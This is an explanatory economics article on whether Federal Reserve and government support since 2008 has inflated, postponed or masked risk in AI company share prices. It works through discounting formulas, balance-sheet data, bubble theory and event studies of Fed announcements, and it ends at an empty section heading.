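# Government and central-bank support since 2008 and the risk in AI share prices

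## The claim, and what governments and central banks have done since 2008

Since the 2008 financial crisis, central banks have kept interest rates low for long stretches and bought trillions of dollars of bonds. Governments have run large deficits and rescued banks and other companies. Share prices rose steeply over the same years, especially those of American technology companies, and lately many of the largest gains have gone to companies that build artificial intelligence or supply its chips and data centres. Some investors, economists and officials argue that official support has postponed falls in technology shares, making the gains of the AI boom look safer than they are.

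### The argument and the people who make it

In the strongest version of the argument, most of an AI company's value lies in profits it may earn many years from now, and investors pay more for distant profits when safe interest rates are low. Central banks pushed those rates down. When shares still fell hard in 2008 and 2020, central banks and governments stepped in, and prices eventually recovered. Investors, on this view, reasonably concluded that large losses would not last because governments and central banks would stop them, so they paid more for risky shares and accepted lower returns. That conclusion holds only while help can come again, and high inflation or heavy public debt could one day rule that out.

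In *AI has been known to hallucinate. So have financial markets* (2026), Andrew Sheng, a former central banker and financial regulator, applied this reasoning to the AI boom. The column also appeared in Malaysia's The Star as *Summer bubbles, autumn blues* (2026). He pointed to Anthropic, an AI developer that investors valued in May 2026 at $965 billion, about twenty times its estimated revenue of $47 billion for the year. He argued that such prices need "excess market liquidity", meaning plenty of cheap money, because bubbles that depend on borrowing cannot form when money is scarce and expensive. He traced the cheap money to government deficits and loose monetary policy.

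Sheng's own figures only partly fit this. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, was holding its interest rate at 3.5 to 3.75 per cent, and 30-year government bonds paid around 5 per cent. Borrowing was much more expensive than in the years after 2008, when the Fed's rate was near zero. But consumer prices were rising by 4.2 per cent a year, so the Fed's rate was below inflation, and in that sense borrowing was still cheap.

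The theory behind such columns is older than the AI boom. *The Illusion of the Perpetual Money Machine* (Sornette and Cauwels, 2012), by two researchers at ETH Zurich, argues that an economy growing by 2 to 3 per cent a year cannot pay all its investors 10 to 15 per cent for long, because a financial asset is a claim on income that somebody has to produce. In the paper's account, bubbles fill the gap for a while, and when one bursts, the central bank makes credit cheap, which feeds the next. The Fed eased after the crash of October 1987, and the Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares later rose fivefold in the five years from 1995. After that boom collapsed, the Fed cut its rate from 6.5 per cent in 2000 to 1 per cent in 2003, and house prices rose sharply. The paper treats the near-zero rates and bond purchases that followed 2008 as the same remedy again.

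Sornette and Cauwels compared this with the management of forest fires. Southern California tries to put out every fire, and it has few small fires but frequent very large ones. Baja California in Mexico, which has nearly the same climate and vegetation, lets fires burn and has many small ones and almost no large ones. When the managers of Yellowstone Park stopped fighting fires after decades of suppression, the accumulated wood fed a huge fire. Sornette and Cauwels therefore wanted support to end gradually.

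Part of their evidence is the wealth of American households, which stayed between 300 and 350 per cent of yearly national output for about four decades, then climbed above 450 per cent before both the 2000 and the 2008 crashes. These figures show that wealth twice grew faster than output, but not that the Fed caused it. Their models also predicted a critical point for American debt near the end of the 2010s, but the decade ended without one, and the slump of 2020 began with a virus.

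Two people in high office have made similar arguments. One is Kevin Warsh, who became chair of the Fed in 2026 and was one of its governors in 2008. He supported the first round of bond purchases, disagreed with the second and resigned soon after the Fed announced it. In his lecture *Commanding Heights*, Warsh (2025) offered a theory of "economic imprinting", in which each intervention leaves behind more debt and more badly invested capital, which magnify the next shock and force the Fed to do still more. He was discussing the whole economy and gave no figures on shares.

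In *The Fed's New "Gain-of-Function" Monetary Policy*, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, argued that bond purchases do more to change the rate at which investors discount an asset's income than to change the income itself. Any extra spending by asset owners may therefore reverse once rates return to normal. He also took up the policy analyst Karen Petrou's complaint that the Fed's habit of rescuing asset owners has weakened market discipline. In a later article, quoted in *Is Bessent Right About the Fed?* (Jayakumar, 2025), Bessent described the outcome as "a de facto backstop for asset owners".

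The economist Paul Krugman answered him sharply in *Scott Bessent, Sleazy Smearer*. He recalled that opponents of the bond purchases had predicted inflation, and that inflation then stayed below the Fed's 2 per cent target for almost a dozen years. This is a fair criticism of their record as forecasters, but it doesn't settle the question of share prices.

### Level, postponement and masking

The argument combines three claims, and evidence for one of them is often evidence for that one only.

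The level claim is that official support has made share prices higher than they would otherwise be. If this is true, share prices should rise when the Fed eases more than investors expected and fall when it tightens more than they expected, and much of each change should last. A supporter of the claim must also separate the Fed's effect from other causes of low interest rates. Replying to Warsh in Fortune, the journalist Jon Hilsenrath noted that China was holding down American rates by buying US government bonds long before the Fed began its own purchases.

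The postponement claim is that support has cut short price falls that would otherwise have gone further. Evidence for this would be falls that end soon after help arrives, and similar falls that go deeper where no help came. The word "postponed" also implies that the rest of the fall is still to come, which need not be true. In a panic, people sell sound shares because they need cash, and a central bank that lends them the cash may prevent a needless loss without causing a later one.

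The masking claim is that expected rescue makes shares look less risky than they are, so investors demand too little return for holding them. Many investors do expect rescue. *What a wobbling stock market means for Fed rate hikes* (Irwin, 2026) describes this belief, nicknamed the "Fed put", as an article of faith in financial markets. Confirming the claim would require evidence that investors accept a smaller reward for risk when their faith in rescue grows, and that this faith is partly mistaken. If rescue comes every time, shares are in fact safer for their owners, and someone else, such as taxpayers, bears the cost. That would be moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else is expected to bear part of the loss, but shareholders would have judged their own risk correctly.

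The level claim can hold while the other two fail, as a small calculation shows. A share gives its owner part of a company's future profits. To price it today, investors mark down each future payment, because money later is worth less than money now and because the payment may never arrive. The discount rate is the yearly rate of this markdown. It equals a safe interest rate plus the equity risk premium, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds.

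Suppose a company will pay $4 a share next year and 3 per cent more each year after that. The safe rate is 3 per cent and the equity risk premium is 4 per cent, so the discount rate is 7 per cent. Under the Gordon-Shapiro formula, a standard formula for steadily growing payments, the share price is next year's payment divided by the discount rate minus the growth rate, or 4 ÷ (0.07 − 0.03) = $100. If the central bank then lowers the safe rate to 2 per cent permanently, on a schedule that ignores the stock market, the discount rate falls to 6 per cent and the price rises to 4 ÷ (0.06 − 0.03), or about $133. This support raises the price by a third even though the central bank has not stopped a fall in the market, investors are not counting on a rescue, and they still demand 4 per cent for the risk. From then on, they earn 6 per cent a year instead of 7.

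If instead the safe rate stays at 3 per cent and faith in a rescue lowers the equity risk premium from 4 per cent to 3, the price is again $133. An observer who sees only the price cannot tell the two cases apart, but the owner faces a different risk in each. In the low-rate case the share loses its gain if interest rates rise, whereas in the expected-rescue case it loses the gain when investors stop believing in the rescue, which is most likely in the middle of a crash.

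Sornette and Cauwels cite the formula in support of their opening step, but it also shows a slip in their reasoning. In the example, shareholders can earn 7 per cent a year for ever from a company that grows by 3 per cent, because they take 4 per cent out as dividends and may spend it. The total value of all shares cannot outgrow the economy for ever, but the yearly return on them can exceed the economy's growth rate, though hardly by enough to reach 10 or 15 per cent.

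### The tools of support

The policy rate is the short-term interest rate that a central bank sets. In the United States it is the federal funds rate, at which banks lend to each other overnight. The Fed's Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) chooses a target range for it. Other short-term rates follow almost at once, and long-term rates follow to the extent that investors expect the change to last.

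By December 2008 the policy rate was close to zero and the Fed wanted to do more. It turned to quantitative easing, large purchases of bonds meant to lower long-term interest rates. The Fed buys government bonds (Treasuries) and mortgage bonds from investors and pays with newly created reserves, which are deposits that commercial banks hold at the Fed. The extra demand raises bond prices. Because a bond's payments are fixed, a higher price means a lower yield for the next buyer. Some investors who sell their bonds then buy shares. The Fed itself buys no shares, but the Bank of Japan has bought funds that hold them. In remarks reproduced in Conversable Economist's *A Foretaste of Warsh as Chair of the Federal Reserve* (2026), Warsh described the balance sheet as a second policy instrument beside the policy rate.

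Quantitative tightening is the reverse of quantitative easing. In *The Federal Reserve's Response to the Global Financial Crisis*, Kamkoum (2023) uses the term only for outright sales of bonds, but most people use it for the Fed's main method, which is letting bonds mature without replacing them.

All of this is monetary support, which exchanges one asset for another and gives nobody an income directly. Fiscal support comes from the government's budget, through spending, tax cuts, grants, guarantees or the purchase of stakes in companies. In the United States it normally needs a vote in Congress, and it usually adds to the public debt. It can also raise a company's profits directly, while monetary support affects share prices mainly through the discount rate and, more slowly, through the state of the economy. In practice the two are hard to separate. Warsh argued that Congress found it easier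 to spend because the Fed, as the most important buyer of government debt since 2008, was holding down the cost of borrowing.

### The main interventions, 2008 to 2025

The table lists the main American measures. The last column gives the Fed's total assets, the usual measure of its balance sheet, at the end of each step. The amounts are rounded from the Fed's weekly accounts, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes as FRED's *Assets* series.

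| Period | Measure | Fed total assets at the end ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| January–December 2008 | The Fed cuts the policy rate from 4.25% to 0–0.25% and lends heavily to banks and markets | 2.2 (0.9 before the crisis) |
| October 2008 and February 2009 | Congress authorises $700 billion for rescues, then about $800 billion of stimulus | – |
| November 2008–March 2010 | First round of quantitative easing: mortgage bonds, later Treasuries too | 2.3 |
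| November 2010–June 2011 | Second round: $600 billion of Treasuries | 2.9 |
| September 2011–December 2012 | The Fed exchanges short-term Treasuries for long-term ones | 2.9 |
| September 2012–October 2014 | Third round: monthly purchases with no end date set in advance | 4.5 |
| December 2015–December 2018 | The Fed raises the policy rate in steps to 2.25–2.5% | – |
| October 2017–July 2019 | First quantitative tightening | 3.8 |
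| July–October 2019 | Three rate cuts, to 1.5–1.75% | 4.0 |
| March 2020–March 2022 | Policy rate back to 0–0.25%, fourth round of purchases, emergency lending | 8.9 |
| March 2020–March 2021 | Congress passes pandemic relief worth about $5 trillion | – |
| March 2022–July 2023 | The Fed raises the policy rate to 5.25–5.5% | – |
| June 2022–November 2025 | Second quantitative tightening | 6.5 |
| September–December 2024 | Three rate cuts, to 4.25–4.5% | 6.9 |
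| September, October and December 2025 | Three quarter-point rate cuts, to 3.5–3.75% | 6.6 |

After more than three years of tightening, the Fed's balance sheet was still about seven times its size before the crisis. The Fed has also expanded its balance sheet for reasons other than stimulus. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fed's Balance Sheet and Quantitative Tightening*, it started buying assets again in 2019 because banks needed more reserves for its system of controlling interest rates to work. It did something similar at the end of 2025. The Fed reported that its Treasury holdings grew by $174 billion between September 2025 and March 2026, but its total assets grew by only $49 billion, partly because its holdings of other bonds were still shrinking.

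The measures of 2020 had several purposes. The Federal Reserve's *Recent Developments* lists bond purchases to get the Treasury and mortgage-bond markets working again, dollar loans to foreign central banks, and emergency programmes that supported credit to households, businesses and local governments. BasisPoint Insight's *Is Bessent Right About the Fed?* explains that Bessent, a critic of the Fed, accepts the emergency lending of 2008 and 2009 but objects to the purchases from 2010 onward, which he considers ineffective in raising growth and inflation. The same article says that the purchases of 2020 did push up asset prices. "Support since 2008" therefore covers bank rescues, stimulus and routine upkeep of the payments system, and there is no reason to expect each to have the same effect on shares.

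### Why a chart of the balance sheet proves little

The Fed's balance sheet and the Nasdaq rose together from 2009 to 2014 and again in 2020 and 2021, but they stopped moving together when the balance sheet shrank. A popular chart overlays the two, and viewers conclude that the Fed's money drove the shares, though any two things that grow over a decade will look related on such a chart. The periods when the balance sheet shrank are more informative. Total assets in the FRED series fell 10 per cent, from $7.81 trillion on 22 November 2023 to $7.03 trillion on 23 October 2024, while the Nasdaq rose by more than a quarter. Over the whole of the second tightening, the Fed shed about $2.4 trillion of assets, and the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, still had three years of double-digit gains in a row. By 11 November 2026 total assets had risen back to $6.76 trillion, in a month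 when AI shares were falling.

This does not refute the level claim. Investors buy on what they expect, so prices can move on the day the Fed announces a bond purchase, months before its assets grow. Profits and hopes for AI may also have lifted shares in 2023 and 2024 despite the tightening, and shares might have risen further without it.

The Fed's total assets are also a poor gauge of the cash available to investors. In 2020 the government's account at the Fed grew from $372 billion to $1,635 billion, according to a Federal Reserve table, and investors could not use that money while it stayed there. In the six months to September 2025, the Fed's liabilities fell by only $133 billion, but the deposits that banks hold with it fell by $451 billion because the government was refilling its account.

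Support tends to arrive when markets are weak, which makes its effect on share prices hard to judge. Sornette and Cauwels cite a 2004 analysis by Wei-Xing Zhou and Sornette, which found that the Fed's rate moved in the same direction as the S&P 500, one to two months later. The Fed cut rates after shares had fallen, so a reader who ignored the delay would wrongly conclude that rate cuts hurt shares. Sornette and Cauwels concluded that the Fed had come to set rates in response to the stock market. That is possible, but shares and the Fed may also both respond to a weakening economy, with shares responding faster.

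Suppose shares priced at 100 would have fallen by 40 per cent in a crisis, but official support limits the fall to 25 per cent. They end at 75 instead of 60, so support has made them a quarter more valuable than they would have been. The record shows the support and the 25 per cent fall, but not the 40 per cent fall that would have happened without support.

Researchers can only estimate that missing number, and the estimate depends heavily on the method. Kamkoum's study, which looks at economic output rather than share prices, uses interrupted time-series analysis. This method compares a statistic after an event with what it would have been had its earlier pattern continued. The study estimates that American output per person at the end of 2018 was 14 per cent higher than it would have been without quantitative easing. If that were even roughly right, part of the rise in share prices would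 reflect real business that companies would otherwise have lost. But the figure is very large, and the method cannot easily separate the effect of the bond purchases from everything else that changed after 2008, including the recovery that normally follows a deep recession. Applied to the Nasdaq, the same method could credit the Fed with profits that companies made from smartphones, cloud computing and AI chips.

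## How interest rates enter the price of an AI company's shares

A lower interest rate can raise a share's price by a third or by almost nothing, depending on how far in the future the company's profits are, how long they last and why the rate fell.

### The constant-growth formula

The Gordon-Shapiro formula, which gave the prices of $100 and $133 earlier, follows from the return a buyer requires over a single year. Let P be today's share price and D next year's payout per share, counting dividends and share buybacks. Let g be the payout's yearly growth rate and r the discount rate, which is the yearly return investors require.

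Someone who buys the share today and sells it in a year receives D plus the selling price. The next buyer faces the same stream of payouts, except that each is larger by g, and so pays P(1 + g). For the first buyer to earn exactly r,

P(1 + r) = D + P(1 + g)

Taking P(1 + g) from both sides leaves P(r − g) = D, and therefore

P = D / (r − g)

The formula works only if r is greater than g. Otherwise the payouts grow at least as fast as investors mark them down, and the sum has no limit. So g can't be the 50 or 100 per cent growth rate of a young AI company. An analyst has to estimate profits year by year while growth is fast, then apply the formula from the year when growth settles down. Both r and g must include inflation, or both must leave it out. If inflation adds two points to each, the price doesn't change.

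The economist John Cochrane used the same formula when he wrote about the fall in American shares in early 2018, splitting r into a long-term real interest rate and a risk premium. Shares then cost about 40 times their yearly dividends, which implies a gap between r and g of only 2.5 percentage points. If r fell by half a point, the ratio would rise 25 per cent, to 50. If r rose by half a point, the ratio would fall about 17 per cent, to 33. When shares are more expensive relative to dividends, the gap is narrower and a small change in r has a larger effect on the price.

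### What a one-point fall in the discount rate is worth

If r is 8 per cent and g is 4 per cent, the price is 1 ÷ 0.04, or 25 times next year's payout. If r falls to 7 per cent and the company's prospects stay the same, the price rises by a third, to 1 ÷ 0.03, or 33.3 times the payout.

If g falls to 3 per cent along with r, the gap is four points again and the price is still 25 times the payout. This happens easily, because interest rates often fall when people expect a weaker economy. Cochrane explains that people who expect to be much richer later need a higher interest rate to persuade them to save today, and that faster growth also raises the return on new capital. He estimates that an extra point of growth goes with a real interest rate that is half a point to two points higher. If the two move one for one, a change in growth does not change the ratio of price to payout.

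AI may already be pushing up real interest rates. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, puts the capital spending of the five largest investors in AI data centres at $200 billion in 2024 and close to $1 trillion by 2027. Other things equal, this demand for funds raises real rates, though weaker housing investment has so far offset much of it. A company at the centre of the boom may still gain, because its own growth can rise by more than the interest rate, whereas a supermarket chain faces the higher rate without the extra growth.

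A fall in interest rates raises the value of a short-lived asset by less than that of a long-lived one. A machine that earns $100 a year for five years, and is then worthless, is worth $399 at 8 per cent and $410 at 7 per cent. The gain is only about 2.7 per cent because even the last payment is just five years away.

These figures all assume that r changes permanently, but the Fed directly controls only an overnight rate. If r is 7 per cent for a single year and 8 per cent ever after, the share with 4 per cent growth gains only 0.9 per cent. Cochrane doubts that the Fed can move real rates for long, and he sees little correlation between its short-term rate and the rates on terms of ten years or more that matter for shares. Recent events partly support him. In September 2026 the Fed raised its rate by a quarter point, back to the range of 3.75 to 4 per cent that it had set in October 2025,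 but the ten-year Treasury yield was higher than it had been then. The yield had touched its highest level since 2007 the day before the Fed's move, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Stocks slide toward lowest level since July after Warsh's hawkish press conference*.

### Krugman's argument that the Fed cannot rescue AI shares

Shares in the seven largest American technology companies, the "Magnificent 7", fell for most of a month in late 2025 as investors worried about an AI bubble. On a Monday in November, they recovered much of the loss after remarks by Fed officials raised the odds of a December rate cut. In *Warning*, Krugman argued that this rebound made no economic sense.

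Krugman's reasoning starts from discounting. At an interest rate of 1 per cent, $100 due in twenty years is worth $82 today, and at 6 per cent it is worth $31. If the $100 is due in two years, it is worth $98 or $89. Interest rates therefore greatly affect the value of a house, which lasts for generations, but have little effect on the value of anything that wears out quickly. Digital equipment becomes obsolete especially fast, and Krugman doubted that a data centre under construction in 2025 would be worth anything in ten years. He concluded that Fed policy should have "little to no impact" on the value of the seven companies, and added that repeated rate cuts had failed to save technology shares in 2001.

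The economist Servaas Storm goes further, warning that specialised AI chips and servers may be economically obsolete within two or three years. With equal payments over three years, a one-point fall in r raises the hardware's value by only 1.8 per cent, so Krugman is right about the hardware.

But a share is also a claim on the profits from all the equipment the company will buy later, for as long as it exists. Whether that later equipment adds anything to today's share price depends on competition. If any rival can buy the same chips and rent them out, the price of computing falls until each new data centre earns back only its cost plus a normal return. Future data centres then add nothing to today's share price, and the company's shares are worth little more than the equipment already in place. If the company has something that rivals can't buy, such as customers who find it hard to leave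 or a better design team, each generation of equipment earns more than a normal return. The share's duration, meaning the sensitivity of its price to the discount rate, then depends on how long that advantage lasts.

The table shows how much this matters. It assumes that payouts grow by 4 per cent a year while the company keeps its advantage, then stop. Prices are multiples of next year's payout.

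| How long the advantage lasts | Price at r = 8% | Price at r = 7% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.3 | 4.4 | 2.8% |
| 10 years | 7.9 | 8.3 | 5.0% |
| 20 years | 13.2 | 14.5 | 9.1% |
| 40 years | 19.5 | 22.6 | 16.3% |
| For ever | 25.0 | 33.3 | 33.3% |

Krugman understates the effect by treating the shares as if they lasted only as long as the chips. But the familiar estimate that a permanent one-point cut in interest rates raises the share price by a third assumes that the company's advantage never ends. If the advantage lasts forty years, which is a very long time to lead a technology industry, the gain is only half as large. If investors expect the company to stay ahead for ten or twenty years, the gain is 5 to 9 per cent, which is useful but too small to make up for a collapse in expected profits.

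Krugman may also have been right about that Monday for a reason other than the one he gave. Investors were hoping for a quarter-point cut. A cut that lowers r for one year adds about 0.2 per cent to the price of any share that pays nothing during that year, however long the company lasts. If the cut lowers r permanently, a share with perpetual growth of 4 per cent gains 6.7 per cent. A large jump in prices makes sense only if investors took the officials' remarks as news about interest rates for many years ahead, or about the Fed's readiness to help. Otherwise the jump came from investors' mood, as Krugman argued.

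### A chipmaker, a hyperscaler and a company without profits

A chipmaker such as Nvidia sells the equipment and owns little of it. Rapid obsolescence costs its customers money but also brings them back for the next model, so the chipmaker's profits can outlast any one generation of chips. A rival's better chip or a halt in customers' spending could end those profits. If investors are paying for a few years of extraordinary orders, as Krugman's view would suggest, a permanent one-point cut in interest rates adds 2 or 3 per cent to the share price. The same cut adds several times as much if they are paying for a lead that carries over from one generation of chips to the next.

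A hyperscaler, a company that runs very large cloud data centres, owns the equipment that wears out. But it usually also owns older businesses, such as Alphabet's search advertising or Microsoft's office software, which investors may expect to earn money for decades. Krugman's argument applies to the data centres but not to these older businesses, so it doesn't support his conclusion about the Magnificent 7 as a whole. For a hyperscaler's shareholders, the main danger is that the company overspends on short-lived equipment. If a data centre costs $400 million and earns $60 million a year for five years, it earns only $300 million in total. The project would lose money even at an interest rate of zero, so the Fed couldn't make it profitable by cutting rates.

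On paper, a loss-making AI company has the longest duration. Suppose it pays out nothing for ten years and then starts a payout that grows by 4 per cent a year for ever. A fall in r from 8 to 7 per cent raises its price by 46 per cent, because every dollar is at least eleven years away. On Krugman's view, the dollars may never come, since competitors' newer models can make today's models worthless before the company has earned anything. That doubt lowers the price but not the percentage gain, because a company with a 20 per cent chance of success is worth a fifth as much as one certain to succeed, whichever rate applies. It also makes the chance of success more important than the Fed, as a drop from 20 per cent to just under 14 would cancel the whole gain. Such a company also depends on investors' money until it makes a profit, and it may run out of cash before then when rates rise and investors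 become choosier.

### What Powell said about AI investment

How much companies build and how much their shares are worth are separate questions, though people often use evidence about one to answer the other. Suppose a company is considering a $400 million data centre that will last five years. If it expects to earn $98 million a year, the project loses money at a discount rate of 8 per cent and is slightly profitable at 7, so the interest rate determines whether the company builds it. If it expects $150 million a year, the return is about 25 per cent, and the company will build at either rate. Its share price may still be very sensitive to interest rates, because it includes the value of profits from data centres that the company won't build for another twenty years.

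On 29 October 2025, after the Fed had cut its rate by a quarter point, Chris Rugaber of the Associated Press asked Jerome Powell, then its chair, whether further cuts might fuel too much investment in AI or a bubble. Powell didn't think spending on data centres was "especially interest sensitive" compared with some other sectors, because companies were acting on long-run judgements about productivity. He also said he didn't know how the investments would work out. EconomicGreenfield's *Jerome Powell’s October 29, 2025 Press Conference* (2025) reproduces his answers from the Fed's preliminary transcript.

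Michael McKee of Bloomberg then suggested to Powell that lower rates were pushing up asset prices. Powell again answered about data centres, saying that companies saw a very high present value in them, so "it's not about 25 basis points here or there" (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). This matches the $150 million project as a statement about investment, but it doesn't address McKee's point about asset prices, and Powell had just declined to judge whether shares were overvalued. His third answer was more relevant to share prices. He compared the boom with the 1990s and said that the highly valued companies of 2025 "actually have earnings". A company that already earns a lot gets more of its value from near-term earnings, so its shares have a shorter duration than those of a dot-com company that had only an idea.

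The evidence since then mostly supports Powell on small changes in rates. Horwich reports that interest rates have held back housing construction while spending on AI equipment has risen sharply. Krugman notes that economists have long struggled to find any effect of interest rates on business investment. In *No, AI Doesn't Justify Lower Interest Rates*, he also notes that long-term rates were higher throughout the technology boom of the 1990s than in early 2026.

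Two days after Powell spoke, Ma (2025) reported in *Powell suggested tech giants fueling the AI boom and GDP hardly care* that Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had made $78 billion of capital investments in a single quarter, 89 per cent more than a year earlier. The article's headline presented this as proof that Powell was right. It's weak proof, because rates were falling, and more spending after a rate cut can't show that companies ignore rates. Their spending during a long rise in rates would be a better test.

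A rate rise also does less harm to a company that builds from its own profits than to one that must borrow, especially if lenders start refusing loans. In the same article, Morgan Stanley expected the hyperscalers to spend about $3 trillion through 2028 and to cover only about half of it from their own cash flow. Meta had just sold $30 billion of bonds, and UBS estimated that private lenders were putting at least $50 billion a quarter into AI. *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh’s warning to AI investors* (Estrada, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Warsh, Powell's successor, was warning that the AI spending boom was not immune to higher borrowing costs. The two chairs don't flatly contradict each other, because Powell was talking about a quarter point and Warsh about higher borrowing costs in general, after a rate rise and with bond yields close to 5 per cent.

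Investment also affects interest rates. In March 2026 Powell said that building data centres was putting pressure on the prices of the goods and services that go into them, according to Fortune (2026). Alisdair McKay, an adviser at the Minneapolis Fed, told Horwich that the rise in share prices since late 2022 was probably also adding between 0.5 and 1 per cent of national output to consumer spending each year. If the Fed raises rates in response, the boom will have increased the rate at which investors discount AI companies' future profits.

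### Bond purchases and the equity risk premium

In the examples above, r fell because safe interest rates fell. Quantitative easing may also lower the other part of r, the equity risk premium.

Suppose the Fed buys long-term Treasury bonds from a pension fund. The fund now holds cash that earns less than the bonds did, but it still owes the same pensions, so it buys corporate bonds. Whoever sold those bonds now has the cash and the same problem, and some of these sellers buy shares. Each purchase passes the cash to somebody else, and the prices of riskier assets rise until their expected return is low enough that investors are content to hold the cash. Economists call this the portfolio-balance channel. It depends on investors such as pension funds and insurers, who can't accept a lower return.

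If the safe rate is 3 per cent, the risk premium 5 per cent and growth 4 per cent, the share costs 25 times its payout. If the premium falls to 4.5 per cent, the share costs 28.6 times its payout, a gain of 14 per cent with no change in the safe rate or in profits. Ordinary bond purchases could lower the premium even if nobody expected the Fed to rescue shareholders, so a low premium is not enough to establish the masking claim.

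Cochrane is sceptical of the whole channel. In 2018 he answered a Wall Street Journal editorial that blamed the Fed's bond purchases for distorting markets. Long-term real interest rates had been falling since 1980, he wrote, and he could see no break in the trend when the purchases began. He also argued that a low risk premium is normal late in an expansion, because people whose incomes and businesses are doing well are more willing to take risks, while in a slump they fear for their jobs and homes. Share prices had followed this pattern for decades before the Fed bought bonds on a large scale. Finally, with shares at 40 times dividends and the real interest rate near zero, the risk premium minus expected growth had to be 2.5 per cent. This figure had risen since 2000, so either the premium had risen, the opposite of what the Fed's critics supposed, or investors had come to expect slower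 growth.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle the question. If expected growth fell by more than 2.5 points, the risk premium fell too, and nobody can observe either one directly. The unbroken fall in real rates is even weaker evidence, because a four-decade chart can't reveal an effect of a few tenths of a point, and real rates might have stopped falling after 2008 without central-bank bond purchases. Working out how much of the long rise in share prices lower rates can explain requires detailed accounting as well as the formula.

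### Why higher rates may not shrink a bubble

People may also pay more for a share than its future payouts are worth because they expect to sell it for even more. In *Monetary Policy and Rational Asset Price Bubbles*, Galí (2014) calls this excess the bubble component of the price, and calls the discounted value of the payouts the fundamental component. He argues that theory doesn't support the usual view that higher interest rates shrink the bubble component as well as the fundamental one.

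A bubble has no payouts to discount. Investors hold it only if they expect its price to grow as fast as money would at the interest rate, so when the interest rate rises, the bubble has to grow faster. In Galí's simplest model, which ignores the risk premium, a share that pays $3 a year for ever has payouts worth $3 ÷ 0.04 = $75 when the interest rate is 4 per cent. If the share trades at $100, the other $25 is a bubble.

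The central bank now raises the rate to 5 per cent for one year. The fundamental component falls to $74.29, and if the bubble stays at $25, the share drops to $99.29. A year later the rate is back at 4 per cent and the fundamental component is back at $75, but the bubble has grown by 5 per cent to $26.25, compared with $26 if the rate had not risen. The bubble stays about 1 per cent larger from then on than it would have been without the rate rise.

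The argument's weakness is its assumption that the bubble stays at $25 on the day of the announcement. Galí says that theory doesn't determine how the bubble responds that day, and investors might treat the rate rise as a signal to sell. In the example, the rate rise would leave the bubble smaller in the long run only if the bubble lost about 1 per cent at once. Galí also tried a version in which investors mark down the bubble by the same percentage as the payouts. The bubble then shrinks at first but later ends up larger, provided the rate rise fades gradually.

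In his full model, a central bank that raises rates whenever the bubble grows can make asset prices more volatile, and if bubbles are large on average, the best policy is to cut rates as they grow. Whether a bubble is possible at all depends on long-run conditions, not on monetary policy. A bubble that grows at the interest rate can last only if the economy grows at least as fast, since otherwise people's savings would eventually be too small to buy it. This only partly supports Andrew Sheng's column, which blamed cheap money for AI prices. Lasting low rates make such bubbles possible, but in the model a temporary rate cut doesn't start one.

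Other economists have disputed the result. Miao, Shen and Wang (2019) showed that people who had to learn from experience how the economy works would not reach the equilibrium Galí studied. In the equilibrium they would reach, raising rates against a bubble makes it less volatile, as the conventional view holds. Allen, Barlevy and Gale (2017), in *On Interest Rate Policy and Asset Bubbles*, objected that Galí leaves out how higher rates can draw away money that people would otherwise have spent on the bubble. In a later reply, *Monetary Policy and Rational Asset Price Bubbles* (2025), they proved that a central bank can always dampen a bubble by setting a higher rate than investors expected, though it may have to raise the rate aggressively.

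An aggressive rate rise would also lower the value of companies with no bubble in their price, and some of them would cut jobs. Galí recounts that most policymakers before the 2008 crisis preferred to leave bubbles alone, because bubbles are hard to identify or measure and because raising rates against them could do this kind of damage. The dispute also matters for how a rate cut would affect AI shares. A cut raises the value of payouts, but in Galí's model it doesn't enlarge the bubble unless investors treat it as a reason to buy. The theory can't predict whether they will, so we have to look at how prices have moved when the Fed surprised investors.

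## Share prices around central-bank announcements

When the Fed cuts its policy rate by a quarter of a percentage point more than investors expected, American shares typically gain about 1 per cent within a day. Economists disagree about why. If the gain comes from lower interest rates, it supports only the level claim, because the masking claim requires a fall in the equity risk premium.

### How an event study works

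Researchers use event studies to estimate how central-bank announcements affect share prices. They measure the change in prices over a short window around an announcement, usually a day or half an hour, and compare it with the part of the decision that investors had not expected. A short window leaves little time for other news to affect prices. Researchers focus on the unexpected part because investors who are sure of a rate cut pay more for shares before the Fed makes it.

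The change in the price of federal funds futures, contracts whose value depends on the average policy rate over a calendar month, shows how much a Fed decision surprised investors. Suppose the Fed cuts its rate by a quarter point on the 10th of a 30-day month, when investors expected no change. The new rate applies to only 20 of the 30 days, so the average rate implied by the futures price falls by 0.25 × 20/30, or about 0.17 points. Multiplying that fall by 30/20 gives the surprise, a quarter point. If investors had seen a 50% chance of that cut, the futures price would move half as much and the surprise would be an eighth of a point.

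*What Explains the Stock Market's Reaction to Federal Reserve Policy?* (Bernanke and Kuttner, 2005) applied this method to 131 Fed decisions between June 1989 and December 2002. A surprise quarter-point cut raised the American market by about 1.2 per cent in a day. The expected part of rate changes had little effect, and a researcher who ignored expectations would have found almost no link between Fed decisions and share prices.

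The size of the effect depends on a few unusual days. Bernanke and Kuttner found a gain of only about 0.6 per cent when they excluded six of them. One, in August 1991, is reasonable to exclude because shares jumped that day on the collapse of a coup attempt in Russia. But three others were unscheduled interest-rate cuts, in October 1998, January 2001 and April 2001, after which the market rose by between 4 and 5.3 per cent. These cuts most resemble a rescue, so the 0.6 per cent figure is a better guide to routine decisions than to emergencies.

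Bernanke and Kuttner also separated surprises about the level of interest rates from surprises about the timing of changes. If the Fed unexpectedly cuts rates by a quarter point today instead of at its next meeting, and investors' forecast of the rate three months ahead stays the same, shares hardly react. If that forecast also falls by a quarter point, shares gain about 1.6 per cent. This fits the arithmetic of discounting, because a brief change in the interest rate has little effect on the present value of future profits.

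Nagel and Xu (2024), in *Movements in Yields, not the Equity Premium*, found a similar response in 221 scheduled announcements from 1995 to 2022, equivalent to a gain of about 1.3 per cent for a surprise quarter-point cut. That figure is extrapolated from much smaller surprises. The typical one was about 0.04 percentage points and moved the S&P 500 by 0.2 per cent.

### Interest rates or the equity risk premium

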